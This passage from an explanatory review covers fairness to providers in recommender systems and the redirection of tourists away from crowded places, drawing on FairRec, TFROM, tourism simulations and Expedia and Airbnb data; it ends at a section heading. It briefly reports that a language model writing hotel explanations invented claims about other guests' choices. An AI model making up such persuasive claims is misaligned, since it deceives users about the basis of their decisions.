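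Travellers do not normally see one another's lists, so few would feel this envy. The rule is a way to keep a few travellers from getting much worse recommendations than others when the system helps producers. It is strict for a list of 20, where one item makes little difference, and weak for a list of two.

A few producers may get less than the full guarantee, because the first phase can end before it allocates all the copies. This happens when the only copies left are of products already on the next customer's list. Patro and colleagues proved that every producer still appears at least once and that at least $n-k$ of them get the full guarantee.

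The researchers tested FairRec on data from Google Local, with 11,172 reviewers and 855 businesses in and around Manhattan, and from the music site Last.fm, with 1,892 listeners and 17,632 artists. For Google Local, one method of predicting relevance divided a business's average rating by its distance from the customer, and the other used a standard model that learns from past ratings. With ordinary lists of 20 recommendations, the less visible half of the businesses got 32% of all appearances under the first method but only 5% under the second. On Last.fm, the less visible half of the artists got 11%.

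The lists in the Google data have 223,440 places, so an equal share is 261 per business. A 5% share of places for the bottom half of businesses averages about 26 each. With $\alpha$ at 1, FairRec guarantees 261 appearances to at least 835 of the 855 businesses. But that uses nearly all the places, so it amounts to equal exposure, the standard that Patro and colleagues had argued against. A minimum is more meaningful at lower values of $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, each business is guaranteed 130 appearances, and about half the places remain open to competition.

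*Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (Biswas, Patro and colleagues, 2022) reports the losses to customers and businesses at that level. When relevance was based on rating and distance, the average customer's list kept 98.3% of the relevance of an ordinary list. Popular businesses lost more, but even at $\alpha=1$ the average loss of exposure was at most 20% across the datasets, counting businesses that gained exposure as having lost nothing.

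These are losses in the model's own scores, and no diner saw either list. Such small losses are believable where many businesses are almost equally suitable, as with lunch in Manhattan. It would be harder to keep them small in a village with one good hotel and three bad ones.

The same paper introduces a successor, FairRecPlus, which improves the first phase. After each round, it draws a graph of who would prefer whose list. If Ana and Ben each prefer the other's list, they swap. Longer loops of people can trade lists in the same way. Once no loops remain, the algorithm uses the graph to decide who picks first in the next round.

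FairRecPlus reduced envy, but it raised average relevance only from 98.34% to 98.41%. The swapping also takes much more computation. In the worst case, FairRec's running time grows with $mnk$, which is about 190 million for the Google data. FairRecPlus adds a term of $m^4k$, which is about 300 quadrillion. A platform with millions of customers could not run FairRecPlus on all of them at once.

Biswas and colleagues also tried different guarantees for different producers. They rounded each business's rating down to a whole star and set $\alpha$ to 0.2 times the result, so a business with five stars got the full minimum and one with 3.2 stars got 60% of it. FairRec met all of these guarantees with little loss to customers. Varying the guarantees in this way lets a platform combine a minimum with some reward for quality.

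### Providers with several items

FairRec treats each item as a separate producer, but an airline sells many tickets and a hotel company may own dozens of hotels. TFROM, the system that Wu and colleagues developed, sets a target for the provider as a whole. Its "uniform" standard makes the target proportional to the number of items:

$$e_p^{\text{fair}} = E_{\text{total}} \times \frac{|I_p|}{\sum_{q} |I_q|}$$

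Here $|I_p|$ is the number of items that provider $p$ offers and $E_{\text{total}}$ is the total exposure available. The "quality-weighted" standard replaces the number of items with the sum of their predicted scores for all customers. Suppose one airline has ten flights with an average score of 4 and another has twenty with an average of 2. The uniform standard gives the second airline twice as much exposure as the first, while the quality-weighted standard gives both the same amount.

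TFROM fills every customer's first position, then every customer's second, and so on. For each customer, it picks the first item on the original list that would keep its provider within that provider's exposure target. If no item qualifies, it leaves the position empty. At the end, it fills the empty positions with items from the providers that have had the least exposure. The targets therefore act as maximums until that last step, whereas FairRec starts by giving providers a minimum.

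Wu and colleagues also want the loss of quality to be spread evenly among customers, with those who have lost least so far bearing more of it. But from the second position on, their procedure serves the best-off customers first, when the largest number of providers still have room below their targets. This seems likely to favour the customers who should be served later.

A second version handles requests that arrive one at a time. It recalculates the targets as requests come in and fills any gap with the item the customer would like best, so that no single customer bears the burden of correcting a long-standing imbalance.

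One of the three datasets comes from Ctrip, a Chinese online travel agency where one of the researchers worked. It covers 25,190 orders by 3,814 customers for flights from Shanghai to Seoul between 2017 and 2020. The others are Google reviews from California and Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. (The Amazon data do not name the sellers, so the researchers invented 161 of them by grouping items at random.)

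When TFROM made lists for all customers at once, it usually reduced recommendation quality by less than 10%. The loss was larger for short lists under the quality-weighted standard. In the same tests, FairRec did poorly on fairness between providers because equal treatment of items did not produce equal treatment of the companies that sold them. All these results come from past data, so they do not show whether Ctrip's customers would have booked the flights that moved up the lists.

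### Matching each person's taste for popular places

Both algorithms are based on how much attention providers are owed. Another approach is to start from the user and check whether the recommendations are more popular than the places that person normally visits. If they are, correcting the mismatch should help less popular places too.

Forster, Kopeinik and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Context-Awareness and Popularity Calibration on Popularity Bias*, tested this approach, called popularity calibration, on points of interest. They divided places into the most popular 20%, the middle 60% and the least popular 20%. If half of someone's past visits were to places in the top group, 40% to the middle and 10% to the bottom, a calibrated list of ten would have five, four and one. The method chooses the list that maximises

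$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{Rel} - \lambda J$$

where $\text{Rel}$ is the list's predicted relevance and $J$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the mix in the list is from the mix in the person's history. It is 0 when the two match.

The researchers used check-ins from Brightkite, Foursquare and Gowalla and data from Yelp. The Foursquare and Yelp samples had 1,500 people each. For every person, they trained on the earliest 65% of visits, used the next 15% to tune the models and tested on the last 20%. They compared BPR, a standard recommender that ignores context, with two that consider where places are. LORE also uses the order in which people visit places, and USG also uses the visits of similar people. Each recommender produced 150 candidates, and calibration picked ten of them.

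The table shows results without calibration and with $\lambda$ at 1, where calibration takes priority over relevance. Popularity lift is 0 if the recommended places are as popular on average as those in the person's history and 1 if they are twice as popular.

| Recommender | Foursquare accuracy (NDCG) | Foursquare popularity lift | Yelp accuracy (NDCG) | Yelp popularity lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
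| BPR | 0.106 | 2.49 | 0.035 | 2.00 |
| BPR, calibrated | 0.092 | 1.75 | 0.028 | 0.96 |
| USG | 0.094 | 4.53 | 0.036 | 1.80 |
| USG, calibrated | 0.090 | 3.61 | 0.031 | 0.84 |
| LORE | 0.012 | −0.74 | 0.024 | −0.21 |
| LORE, calibrated | 0.022 | −0.51 | 0.028 | −0.09 |

Calibration cut BPR's popularity lift by 30% on Foursquare and 52% on Yelp, and its accuracy by 13% and 20%. A milder setting, tuned to balance the two goals, barely changed BPR's recommendations on Foursquare. Unlike BPR, LORE recommended places that were less popular than people's usual ones, so calibration shifted its lists toward more popular places and made them more accurate.

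People who prefer less popular places had the most to gain. On Foursquare, BPR's popularity lift was 4.33 for the fifth of users with the least popular tastes and 1.23 for the fifth with the most popular. On Yelp, LORE was less accurate than BPR overall but more than twice as accurate for people with the least popular tastes, so a drop in average accuracy can hide an improvement for a minority.

Calibration's effect on providers is less clear, and Forster and colleagues leave it to future work. Even with calibration at full strength, BPR's lists contained too few places from the least popular group, apparently because the 150 candidates included too few of them. The method also controls only how many unpopular places appear, not which ones. If it recommended the same quiet café to everyone in a city, every list would match its user's history while hundreds of other cafés were never recommended.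 And if an earlier recommender filled a user's history with famous places, the next one would be calibrated to that history. In the restaurant simulations, xQuAD also followed people's histories and did far less than tail-boost for unvisited venues.

### When there are only three rooms

A guesthouse with three rooms is full after three bookings, whereas a song can have any number of listeners. Grbovic and Cheng noted the extreme case, an Airbnb home that can take only one party for any set of dates. Once a place is full, more attention doesn't help the host, and it wastes the time of travellers who can't book.

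Giving equal exposure to a guesthouse with three rooms and a hotel with 300 makes little sense. If one in twenty views leads to a booking, 60 views would fill the guesthouse but only 1% of the hotel. Allocating exposure by the number of free rooms would better match what each can use, but the hotel would get a hundred times as much attention when both are empty.

Scarcity also brings back the question of fairness among travellers. Shafiloo and colleagues describe recommending scarce items as an allocation problem, in which giving a room to one person takes it from another. They discuss two recent attempts to make allocation fairer over time. One compensates people who missed something they wanted in an earlier session. The other, EQUALI, uses past interactions and allocations to share scarce items more fairly among both consumers and providers. For example, a traveller who lost the last table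 at a small restaurant on Friday might get an earlier chance at another on Saturday.

A 2026 survey suggests that the field has many methods but little evidence from real use. Researchers have no widely accepted way to judge fairness to several parties at once, and they mostly test on past data. They still know little about how these methods would affect customers' behaviour or providers' decisions to stay on a platform.

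### Attention is not income

Patro and colleagues assume that exposure determines a producer's economic opportunities, but producers with equal exposure can earn very different amounts. Suppose the Grand and the Mill each receive 41 units of exposure. If 10% of the Grand's units lead to a booking at €150 a night, it earns about €615. If 2% of the Mill's units lead to a booking at €60, it earns about €49. The Grand's revenue is more than twelve times the Mill's, before commission and staff costs.

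A platform can also meet an exposure target without helping anyone. FairRec counts the twentieth place on a list the same as the first, so a site could put every business with guaranteed exposure at the bottom. With Wu and colleagues' position weights, 261 appearances in twentieth place count only as much as 59 in first. Such weights close that loophole, but a site could still show a business to people who would never go there, such as a steakhouse to vegetarians. FairRec partly protects against this because each customer gets the best match still available, but the last to pick may be left with poor matches.

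Income would be a better measure than exposure of what providers gain, and a booking platform has the data. But the platform could guarantee income only by guaranteeing bookings, which it can't do without paying for them. Guaranteeing income would also reward a hotel for raising its prices. The platform does control exposure, so it is reasonable to hold the platform responsible for it, as long as nobody mistakes exposure for what providers gain from it.

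The feedback loop also affects quality scores. If the ranking favoured the Grand for years, the Grand will have more reviews, and a model may rate it higher partly for that reason. Biswas and colleagues warn that when relevance scores contain popularity bias, allocating exposure in proportion to them can reproduce the inequality it was meant to correct. That is a strong argument for a minimum level of exposure that doesn't depend on scores. Their variant that bases guarantees on star ratings gives up some of this protection, and a new hotel without a rating would need a separate rule.

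A guaranteed minimum for every provider would also cover places nobody should visit. A dirty hotel would receive its 20 units, and an owner could collect several guarantees by listing one building under several names. A platform would have to check listings before guaranteeing them anything.

Large owners raise a harder question because they can get more exposure without cheating. Under TFROM's uniform standard, a company with 50 holiday flats is due 50 times as much exposure as a woman who lets her spare room. If every owner were due the same total instead, each of the company's flats would get a fiftieth of the spare room's exposure. Travellers might then miss many good flats, and the company would have a reason to open 50 accounts. Biswas and colleagues also use proportional exposure for producers with several products and leave other standards to future research.

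### When fairness to hosts hurts tenants

Whether attention is divided equally among flats or among owners also affects tenants. In Berlin, Duso, Michelsen and colleagues linked the loss of rental homes mainly to commercial listings, the kind a company with 50 flats would have. A rule that gives every listing equal attention therefore gives the most attention to the owners who have taken the most homes from tenants.

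In the example of the four hotels, suppose the Station and the Mill are full-time holiday flats in a building that used to house tenants. The guaranteed minimum moves about 41 units of exposure to them from the Park, which has always been a hotel. Every measure of provider fairness improves. But if the change lasts, holiday letting becomes more profitable, and the owner of the flat next door may try it too. The rent estimates from Barcelona suggest how a fairer ranking could then raise tenants' rents.

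Neither FairRec nor TFROM accounts for this harm. Shafiloo and colleagues list consumers, providers, items and platforms as the usual stakeholders, plus others in particular fields, such as recruiters, but do not mention residents. Researchers have so far extended "multisided" fairness mostly to other participants in the transaction.

The main practical argument for provider fairness is the one that conflicts most with residents' interests. Patro and colleagues argue that producers with too little exposure will leave, which reduces choice for customers and harms the platform. They mention that Airbnb has offered an earnings guarantee to attract hosts. But in a city short of housing, many residents want landlords to give up on tourists and find tenants, even if that harms the platform.

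The interests of providers and residents are more likely to align with restaurants. A neighbourhood restaurant that drops out of an app's recommendations may close, and the people who live nearby lose somewhere to eat. Guaranteeing it a minimum amount of attention could help both its owner and its regulars, unless the regulars don't want to share it with tourists. Whether fairness to providers serves residents therefore depends on what the provider would do without the extra customers and who would use the building instead.

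Existing methods could make that distinction. Biswas and colleagues showed that FairRec can give each producer a different guarantee. The differences need not depend on stars. A platform could set $\alpha$ to 1 for a spare room in the owner's home, 0.5 for a flat let for a few weeks while its owner is away, and 0 for one let to tourists all year. Commercial hosts would complain, with some reason if they hold a valid licence, and some would try to pass as occasional hosts. The platform could catch many of them because its records show how many nights a year each home is occupied.

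## Can redirecting tourists benefit both them and the destination?

In the earlier example of the Square and the Riverside, every tourist sent to the Riverside was worse off, because they all knew both places and liked the Square better. Real tourists know only part of what a city offers. Suppose a visitor to Rome has heard of ten sights but would enjoy a quiet church she hasn't heard of more than any of them. An app that tells her about the church gives her a better day and slightly reduces crowding elsewhere.

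### How limited knowledge makes room for a joint gain

Merinov and Ricci (2024) tested this argument in *Positive-Sum Impact of Multistakeholder Recommender Systems for Urban Tourism Promotion*, using simulations based on records of visits in three tourist cities. They published a longer version in 2026. Ricci explains the method and gives results for Rome, Florence and Istanbul in a TU Wien lecture, *Trustworthy Recommender Systems for Social Good*.

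Each simulated tourist has an "awareness set", the sights she already knows about. Without the app, she chooses only among those. The app's recommendations can add sights to the set, but they don't make any sight more attractive, so recommending a sight she already knows has no effect on her choice.

The app gives each place $j$ the score

$$(1-\lambda)\,\hat{u}_j + \lambda\,v_j$$

and recommends the places with the highest scores. Here $\hat{u}_j$ is the app's estimate of how much the tourist would like the place, based on a few places she has visited before. The destination's value, $v_j$, is positive if the place is not overcrowded and 0 if it is, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the destination's goal.

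The tourist then chooses for herself. In the standard model that Ricci describes, she picks place $j$ with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\beta u_j}}{\sum_{k \in A} e^{\beta u_k}}$$

where $u_j$ is the place's utility to her and $A$ is her awareness set, including anything the app has added. The number $\beta$ controls how reliably she picks what she likes best. At 0 she chooses at random, and at high values she nearly always takes her favourite. The researchers calibrated the model so that simulated tourists without an app got about as much utility from their choices as the real tourists in the records.

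Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a tourist knows of two crowded sights, which she values at 3 and 2. The table shows how her choice changes when the app adds one more place.

| The app adds | Chance that she picks it | Average value to her | Chance that she goes somewhere crowded |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 2.73 | 100% |
| a quiet place worth 4 | 67% | 3.58 | 33% |
| a quiet place worth 1 | 9% | 2.58 | 91% |
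| a crowded place worth 4 | 67% | 3.58 | 100% |

Only the quiet place worth 4 to the tourist benefits both her and the city. To find it, the app needs some information about both her taste and crowding.

### The weights at which both sides gain

Merinov and Ricci measured each side's "uplift", the change in its utility compared with a simulation in which tourists got no recommendations. They tried many values of the weight $\lambda$ with four standard algorithms for estimating preferences, and both uplifts were positive over a range of values.

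In Rome, with an app that had data on three of each tourist's past visits, the upper end of that range was about 0.38. At that weight, the tourists' uplift fell to 0.00 and the destination's was 0.07, or 7% more visits to places that were not overcrowded. At the lower end, the destination broke even and the tourists gained 0.07. Between these two weights, both sides gained. The next table shows how much one side could gain when the other broke even, with a range where the two sides' figures differ.

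| What the app knows | Rome | Florence | Istanbul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only how popular each place is | 0.07 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Three of the tourist's past visits | 0.07 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.04–0.07 |
| All of the tourist's past visits | 0.09 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.05–0.14 |

In the first row, an app that estimated everyone's preferences from popularity alone, and combined that estimate with the destination's goal, did about as well as one that had data on three visits per person. This is encouraging for small cities, because a tourist office could build such an app without collecting personal data.

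If $\lambda$ is below the range, the app introduces tourists to crowded places they had not heard of, as in the last row of the first table. If $\lambda$ is above the range, the app fills the list with quiet places that don't suit tourists, so most go where they would have gone anyway, and the few who follow the advice enjoy themselves less. Merinov and Ricci found that promoting quiet places too little or too much could be bad for both tourists and the destination.

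The simulations measure the destination's gain only by counting visits to places that are not overcrowded. In *Towards Sustainable Recommendations in Urban Tourism*, Merinov (2024) acknowledges that he is assuming that shifting tourists to these places keeps their distribution healthy, by easing congestion and keeping businesses across the city viable. The simulations do not include residents, so they cannot show whether residents would be better or worse off.

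### Why the most famous sights became busier

The 7% figure also doesn't show that a few of Rome's crowded central sights gained visitors in the simulation, although most lost them. Ricci (2026) reports in *Trustworthy Recommender Systems for Multiple Stakeholders* that these few were the most popular sights of all. He explains that tourists already know these sights, value them highly, and don't value any less crowded place more.

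That explains why these sights kept their visitors, but it does not fully explain why they gained more. In the choice formula above, adding an option to someone's set lowers the probability of every other option, so the extra visitors were probably people who had not known about a famous sight until the app recommended it. With a weight of 0.38, the app could still make such recommendations. If $\hat{u}$ and $v$ both run from 0 to 1, a crowded sight that suits the tourist perfectly scores 0.62, ahead of any quiet place with a $\hat{u}$ below 0.39.

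If so, the app could prevent the increase by never recommending the few busiest sights. This still would not reduce the existing crowd, because someone who came to Rome for the Colosseum already knows about it. Tourists' limited knowledge is therefore least useful for redirecting them away from the most crowded sights. Ricci concludes that fewer people will visit these sights only if the recommender makes crowded places less appealing to tourists, which he calls persuasion.

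### When being recommended makes a place more attractive

One way to persuade tourists to choose an alternative is to make it stand out. Recommending a place gives it more "salience", and a photograph, a good description or a spot at the top of the screen may lead people to expect more from it. The first simulation left this effect out. *Simulating the Impact of Recommendation Salience on Tourists Experienced Utility* (Merinov and Ricci, 2025) studies it in another simulation, set in Verona.

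They separated what a tourist expects from what she experiences. Her expectation depends on how popular a sight is, how well its theme suits her and how far away it is. A recommendation temporarily raises the part of her expectation that comes from popularity. Crowding affects her only once she arrives, when queues and cramped rooms make the visit worse than she expected.

For example, suppose a tourist expects a visit to Juliet's House to be worth 8 and a visit to a nearby church to be worth 7, but crowding will reduce the value of the house visit by 3. Without a recommendation, she chooses the house and gets 5. If a recommendation raises her expectation of the church to 8.5, she goes there and gets 7. She is better off by 2 even though the app made her overestimate the church by 1.5, because she had overestimated the house by 3 when she failed to account for the crowd.

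Merinov and Ricci later extended the work to Brixen, a small town in the Italian Alps. They assumed that tourists in both places already knew every sight, so recommendations could help only by drawing attention to particular sights, not by providing new information. They compared three non-personalised recommenders, which suggested sights at random, by popularity or by how uncrowded they were.

Random suggestions did not improve tourists' experience in Verona or Brixen. In Verona, recommending uncrowded sights worked best and was the only method that reduced the harm from crowding. Its benefit grew as the recommendations became more salient. Recommending popular sights also helped tourists a little, by steering them to places that suited them better. In Brixen, both of these methods led tourists to sights they liked better, but neither reduced the harm from crowding, however salient the recommendations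 were. A destination manager therefore can't assume that a method that works in one town will work in another.

Researchers have built a simulator of whole promotion campaigns for South Tyrol, the heavily visited province that includes Brixen. It simulates past visitors to the province and shows each one some promoted destinations on an imaginary online platform. Each simulated tourist either keeps the destination the real person chose or switches to a promoted one. The destination manager can then see how a campaign would redistribute arrivals across the province, and compare campaigns before paying for any.

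Tourism specialists who tried the tool judged it positively. But its simulated tourists can't respond to an advertisement by staying at home, visiting Austria or picking a village that nobody promoted, so the tool is better suited to ranking campaigns than to predicting how many people a campaign would redirect.

### How much depends on the choice model

All these results depend on assumptions about how people choose. In the first table, the quiet place worth 4 attracts 67% of tourists when $\beta$ is 1, but it would attract 40% if $\beta$ were 0.2 and 95% if it were 3. Calibration narrows the range of plausible values, but the researchers calibrated the model to reproduce what people did without the simulated app. A good match does not show that the model also predicts how people respond to advice.

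The awareness set is even harder to check, because a record of visits doesn't show which other places people had heard of and rejected. If most visitors to Rome already know about the quiet church and would rather see the Colosseum, there is no joint gain. Ricci acknowledges that it is hard to find out what users know.

Part of the gain may also come from how the model treats unexplained choices. When a simulated tourist doesn't pick her highest-rated sight, the model counts this as a mistake, so a recommender that steers her back to that sight improves her score. Recommending popular sights helped tourists in Verona and Brixen in this way. But a real tourist may have skipped the Arena because her knee hurt or because she went there last year. Steering her back would then make her day worse, even though her simulated score would improve.

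The strength of salience is another assumption. In an earlier simulation of online choices, Hazrati and Ricci chose to double the utility of any item the system recommended. Simulated users then picked one of the ten recommended items 60% to 70% of the time. A smaller factor would have made the recommender look less powerful.

Ricci replies that the usual alternative, an offline accuracy test, is worse because it assumes that people will repeat their past choices. He compares simulated tourists to crash-test dummies, which let engineers repeat a dangerous test under many conditions without hurting anyone. The comparison is a fair reason to simulate first, but engineers can check a dummy against injuries in real accidents, and there is much less evidence about what tourists do with an app's advice. Ricci himself says that simulation does not replace user studies.

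### Do travellers accept such advice?

Balakrishnan and Wörndl's survey is one of the few to show people a list designed to benefit a city. The researchers asked 101 people to imagine booking an Airbnb in Amsterdam and to rate four lists of homes, without telling them whom each list was meant to serve.

The first list served the traveller, with cheap, well-rated homes near the centre, and over 64% of respondents rated it positively. The platform's list of the most booked homes got just under 60%. The city's list, which left out every home within about 2 km of the centre, got 46% and drew more negative ratings than the traveller's list. The hosts' list, which favoured homes with a high price for their size, got about 37%.

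So the city's list reduced approval, but by less than the hosts' list did. This is probably because homes outside the centre were cheaper, which compensated respondents for the longer journey. Many of their comments mentioned both price and distance. But some respondents who approved of the list might still have booked a home by a canal.

Newer experiments have begun to record choices. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026), 267 people chose a hotel in Vienna and 262 chose an instant coffee. Participants first stated their preferences, then saw four options in random order that met their most important wishes equally well. Two of the four were greener, meaning the hotels had an environmental certificate or the coffees had sustainable packaging. The researchers hid real names, prices and ratings, and did not mention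 sustainability beforehand.

A language model wrote a two-sentence explanation for each option. One group's explanations covered only how the option matched their preferences. For the other three groups, the greener options also had a badge and a sentence about the certificate or packaging. That sentence stated the fact plainly, described its benefits or said that other customers had chosen the option because of it.

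| Explanation of the greener options | Participants who chose one |
|---|---|
| Match with preferences only | 51% |
| Plain fact added | 54% |
| Benefits described | 69% |
| Other customers' choices described | 67% |

The difference between 51% and 54% could easily be chance, but the two larger increases were statistically significant. The results for hotels and coffee were similar. Participants in every group were equally satisfied with their choice, and those who read about benefits or other customers also found it easier to decide. Plain facts made people rate the explanations as more useful without changing what they chose, so a survey that asked only for opinions would not have shown which information people acted on.

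These results may not carry over to quieter places. Participants didn't pay for a room, and the greener hotels were as good a match as the others, so choosing one required no sacrifice. Participants had no strong reason to prefer any of the four, so a well-written sentence could decide the choice. A tourist who gives up a famous fountain for an unknown one, however, may feel she is losing something. The experiment is most relevant to cases like the quiet church, where the app has found an alternative the tourist would like at least as much.

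### When does steering become manipulation?

An app that makes a place seem more appealing for the city's sake is open to the objection that it manipulates people. A traveller who asks where to go reasonably expects an answer chosen for her benefit. If the app makes the church look better because the council wants fewer people in the square, it uses her trust for someone else's purpose.

One defence of steering tourists elsewhere is that every list has to put something first. Travel platforms already order options partly by how much they earn from them, so travellers would not otherwise get a neutral list. Another defence is that a nudge leaves every option available and changes no prices, so the traveller can still walk to the square. Both points are true, but they would also excuse many other practices, including exaggerated advertising, which people are also free to ignore.

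A better defence depends on whether the app informs the traveller or misleads her. Telling her about a church she didn't know, or about a 50-minute queue, gives her information she can use for her own ends, but exaggerating how impressive the church is does not. In the Verona example, inflated expectations happened to cancel out her mistake about the crowd and left her better off. An accurate estimate of the queue would have led her to the same church without the exaggeration.

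Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose rules that could limit how far an app goes. Under the first, the system recommends an outing only if

$$P(V - C + \varepsilon \ge 0) \ge \alpha$$

where $V$ is the traveller's benefit from the activity, $C$ is the cost of getting there and back in time and money, $\varepsilon$ is everything the system can't observe, and $\alpha$ is the confidence it must reach. Suppose a garden outside town has a benefit of 8 and a travel cost of 5, while a nearby church has a benefit of 6 and a cost of 2. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4, the garden has a 77% chance of being worth the trip and the church 84%. With $\alpha$ at 80%, the system may recommend only the church.

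The second rule limits expected regret, the average amount by which the recommended outing falls short of the best one available. If no outing passes, the system can recommend nothing and leave the choice to the traveller. A city could combine these rules with its own goal by promoting the quietest place among those that pass. If the app's estimates were good, this would protect travellers from bad advice given for the city's benefit, but it would not disclose the city's influence on the list.

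Whether to tell tourists that they are being redirected is a separate choice. *A Visitor‐Centric Recommender System for Florentine Museums* (Masini, 2026) presents recommenders as a "soft" tool that policymakers can use to ease overtourism through subtle influence. Silent re-ranking reaches people who never read explanations and avoids lecturing anyone. But 82 of Balakrishnan and Wörndl's 101 respondents wanted to know when other parties' interests affected their results. Of the same respondents, 74 accepted that other factors would sometimes give them imperfect matches, though 76 wanted the system to put their own needs first.

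Secrecy is also risky for the app. The benefit to both tourists and the destination depends on tourists trusting the app's recommendations of places they have never heard of. A tourist who discovers that the council has been moving places up her list can no longer tell which ones were recommended because she would like them, and may go back to the sights she already knows.

The results from Vienna suggest that openness also has a drawback, because plain facts barely changed users' choices. More persuasive wording did change them, but it was not always well founded. The language model that wrote the explanations received the user's preferences and the hotel's attributes but no booking records, yet it sometimes claimed, for example, that many guests in the area had chosen a hotel for its certificate. Halimeh and colleagues checked the environmental claims and found almost all of them supported,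 but this did not establish what other guests had done. They describe persuasion as influence without coercion or deception, and an invented claim about other guests would not meet that standard. A booking platform could make such claims honestly by counting its own bookings, although the true count might be less persuasive.

Neither study compared how people responded to the same re-ranked list with and without an explanation of whose interests had shaped it. That comparison would show how much the explanation reduces redirection. The reduction might be small when the traveller has her own reason to switch, because "no queue, and you said you like frescoes" is both honest and useful to her. If the only reason is to give people living near the square some peace, an open explanation lets her decide whether to help them.

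## What happened when real platforms and cities redirected demand?

Simulated tourists follow rules set by researchers, and participants in the Vienna experiment chose a hotel without paying for a room. Several platforms and cities have changed what real travellers see on screen, but few have published results that separate the effect of the change from other influences.

A randomised experiment best isolates the effect of a change, because chance decides who sees it and the groups should otherwise be alike. In a natural experiment, circumstances expose some people to a change more than others, and researchers have to assume that nothing else explains the difference in outcomes. A before-and-after comparison has no second group, so it also picks up the effects of anything else that happened in the meantime. A comparison of people who chose a tool with people who ignored it may reflect only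 the different holidays they wanted. Page views show that people looked, but not what they did next.

| Case | Kind of evidence | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels in random order on Expedia | randomised experiment | clicks and bookings |
| Emissions labels on a mock booking site | randomised experiment with imaginary trips | flights chosen |
| Emissions labels on US flight sites | natural experiment | flights booked |
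| Bus 116 missing from map apps in Barcelona | before and after | passengers on the bus |
| Airbnb's flexible search | users of the tool against other guests | places and dates booked |
| Crowding information in Kyoto and Bavaria | counts of use | page views |
| Booking.com's sustainability badge | company statement | properties with the badge |

### Hotels in random order

Re-ranking works only if travellers respond to the order of a list. On an ordinary site the top hotels get the most clicks, but that is partly because the algorithm puts the hotels people want at the top. Between November 2012 and June 2013, Expedia showed some customers its usual ranking and others a randomly ordered list, in which a hotel's position did not depend on its appeal. It later released the data for a data science competition.

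Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 of these searches, about a third of which listed hotels in random order. Position clearly affected clicks. After allowing for price, stars and other features, a hotel in the first five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than one in 21st place or below. The advantage was 2.7 points in places 6 to 10 and 0.8 points in places 16 to 20. But once a customer had clicked on a hotel, its position had no detectable effect on whether they booked it.

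About 7% of clicks on the random lists led to a booking. At that rate, moving a hotel from the bottom of the page into the top five would bring it about 62 more clicks and four more bookings per 1,000 searches. The real gain is probably smaller, because the data leave out searches without a click and contain a higher share of successful searches than is normal on Expedia. A platform can get more people to look at a quieter hotel, but they will book it only if it appeals to them.

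When Expedia listed hotels in its usual order, by contrast, those near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click, because they were better matches. Using only those data would have led to an overestimate of the effect of position. Ursu estimated that each step down the list puts customers off as much as a $2.64 price increase would, while estimates from earlier studies without random lists were as high as $35. Any platform risks the same error if it uses its ordinary log to predict how many guests a re-ranking would redirect.

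Ursu also tested why position matters. Expedia often filled places 5, 11, 17 and 23 with advertisements for an unnamed, discounted hotel. Each advertisement pushed the hotels below it down one place without changing their order, which gave customers no new reason to think worse of those hotels, but customers still clicked on them less. Ursu concluded that people click less further down because looking takes effort, not because they read a high position as a sign of quality. This matters for the worry about manipulation because a higher position on Expedia seems mainly to have saved people scrolling, whereas recommendations in the Verona simulation worked by inflating what tourists expected of a place.

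Other work supports the general finding. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* combined data from about a million sessions on Travelocity, another travel site, with randomised experiments on a hotel search engine. It found that ranking hotels by their estimated value to customers can significantly raise the search engine's revenue.

Expedia's customers had already chosen a destination before they saw the list, so the experiment shows that ranking moves people between hotels in one place, but not whether it moves them between cities. Expedia also removed destination names from the data, so outsiders cannot check which neighbourhoods gained guests or use the experiment to study residents.

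### Airbnb's flexible search

Airbnb tried to shift guests between cities. It let them search without fixed dates and browse categories such as beaches or countryside instead of entering a destination. According to TravelMole's *Airbnb tackles overtourism with expanded search options*, chief executive Brian Chesky said that "everyone was just going to the same places" and that the company wanted to spread guests over more places and dates.

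In a November report, Airbnb (2022) stated that its updates were "diverting bookings away from Europe's busiest tourist hotspots". According to Hospitality Net's *Airbnb's Flexible Search boosts sustainable travel in Europe*, guests who used flexible search booked 17.5% less often in Airbnb's 20 most popular European destinations than guests who searched the usual way, and 35.5% more often in places outside the top 400. Skift, a travel news site, reported that flexible search users were also 5.7% more likely to book weekday nights and, in Amsterdam, 32.5% more likely to stay outside the city's inner limits.

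These figures compare guests who chose to use flexible search with guests who didn't. Someone attending a wedding in Rome will search for Rome, while a couple who would be happy beside any lake will try flexible search. The couple would probably have booked somewhere other than Rome even without the tool. Airbnb could measure the tool's effect by hiding it from a random sample of users, much as it tested its new ranking model in a live trial. No such result seems to be public, nor does any independent check of the claim that the tool diverts bookings.

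Even if the tool caused the whole difference, it would hardly relieve the busiest places, because only about one in 20 stays came from flexible search. Suppose 20% of ordinary searchers' stays are in the top 20 destinations. The share among flexible searchers would be 16.5%, and the share among all guests

$$0.95 \times 20\% + 0.05 \times 16.5\% = 19.8\%$$

About 18 in every 10,000 stays would have moved elsewhere. The effect could grow if more guests used the tool, but guests who need persuading are likely to be less flexible than current users.

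Airbnb's *APAC Tourism Dispersal Report* (2026) uses growth rates to make a similar case for Asia and the Pacific. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, searches rose by 144% for Takashima and 67% for Itoshima, both in Japan. Airbnb notes that searches may not match bookings, although nights stayed in Itoshima also rose, by 59%. But growth in a few small places doesn't show that travellers are avoiding large ones. For example, a town that grows by 59% from 1,000 nights gains 590 nights, while a city that grows by 5% from a million gains 50,000.

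Airbnb's figures also cover only where guests sleep, which is not always where they spend the day. Someone who books a flat on the edge of Amsterdam may take the tram to the canals every morning. Finding out whether residents of the centre noticed any relief would require counting people in the streets or asking the residents.

### A bus that disappeared from the map

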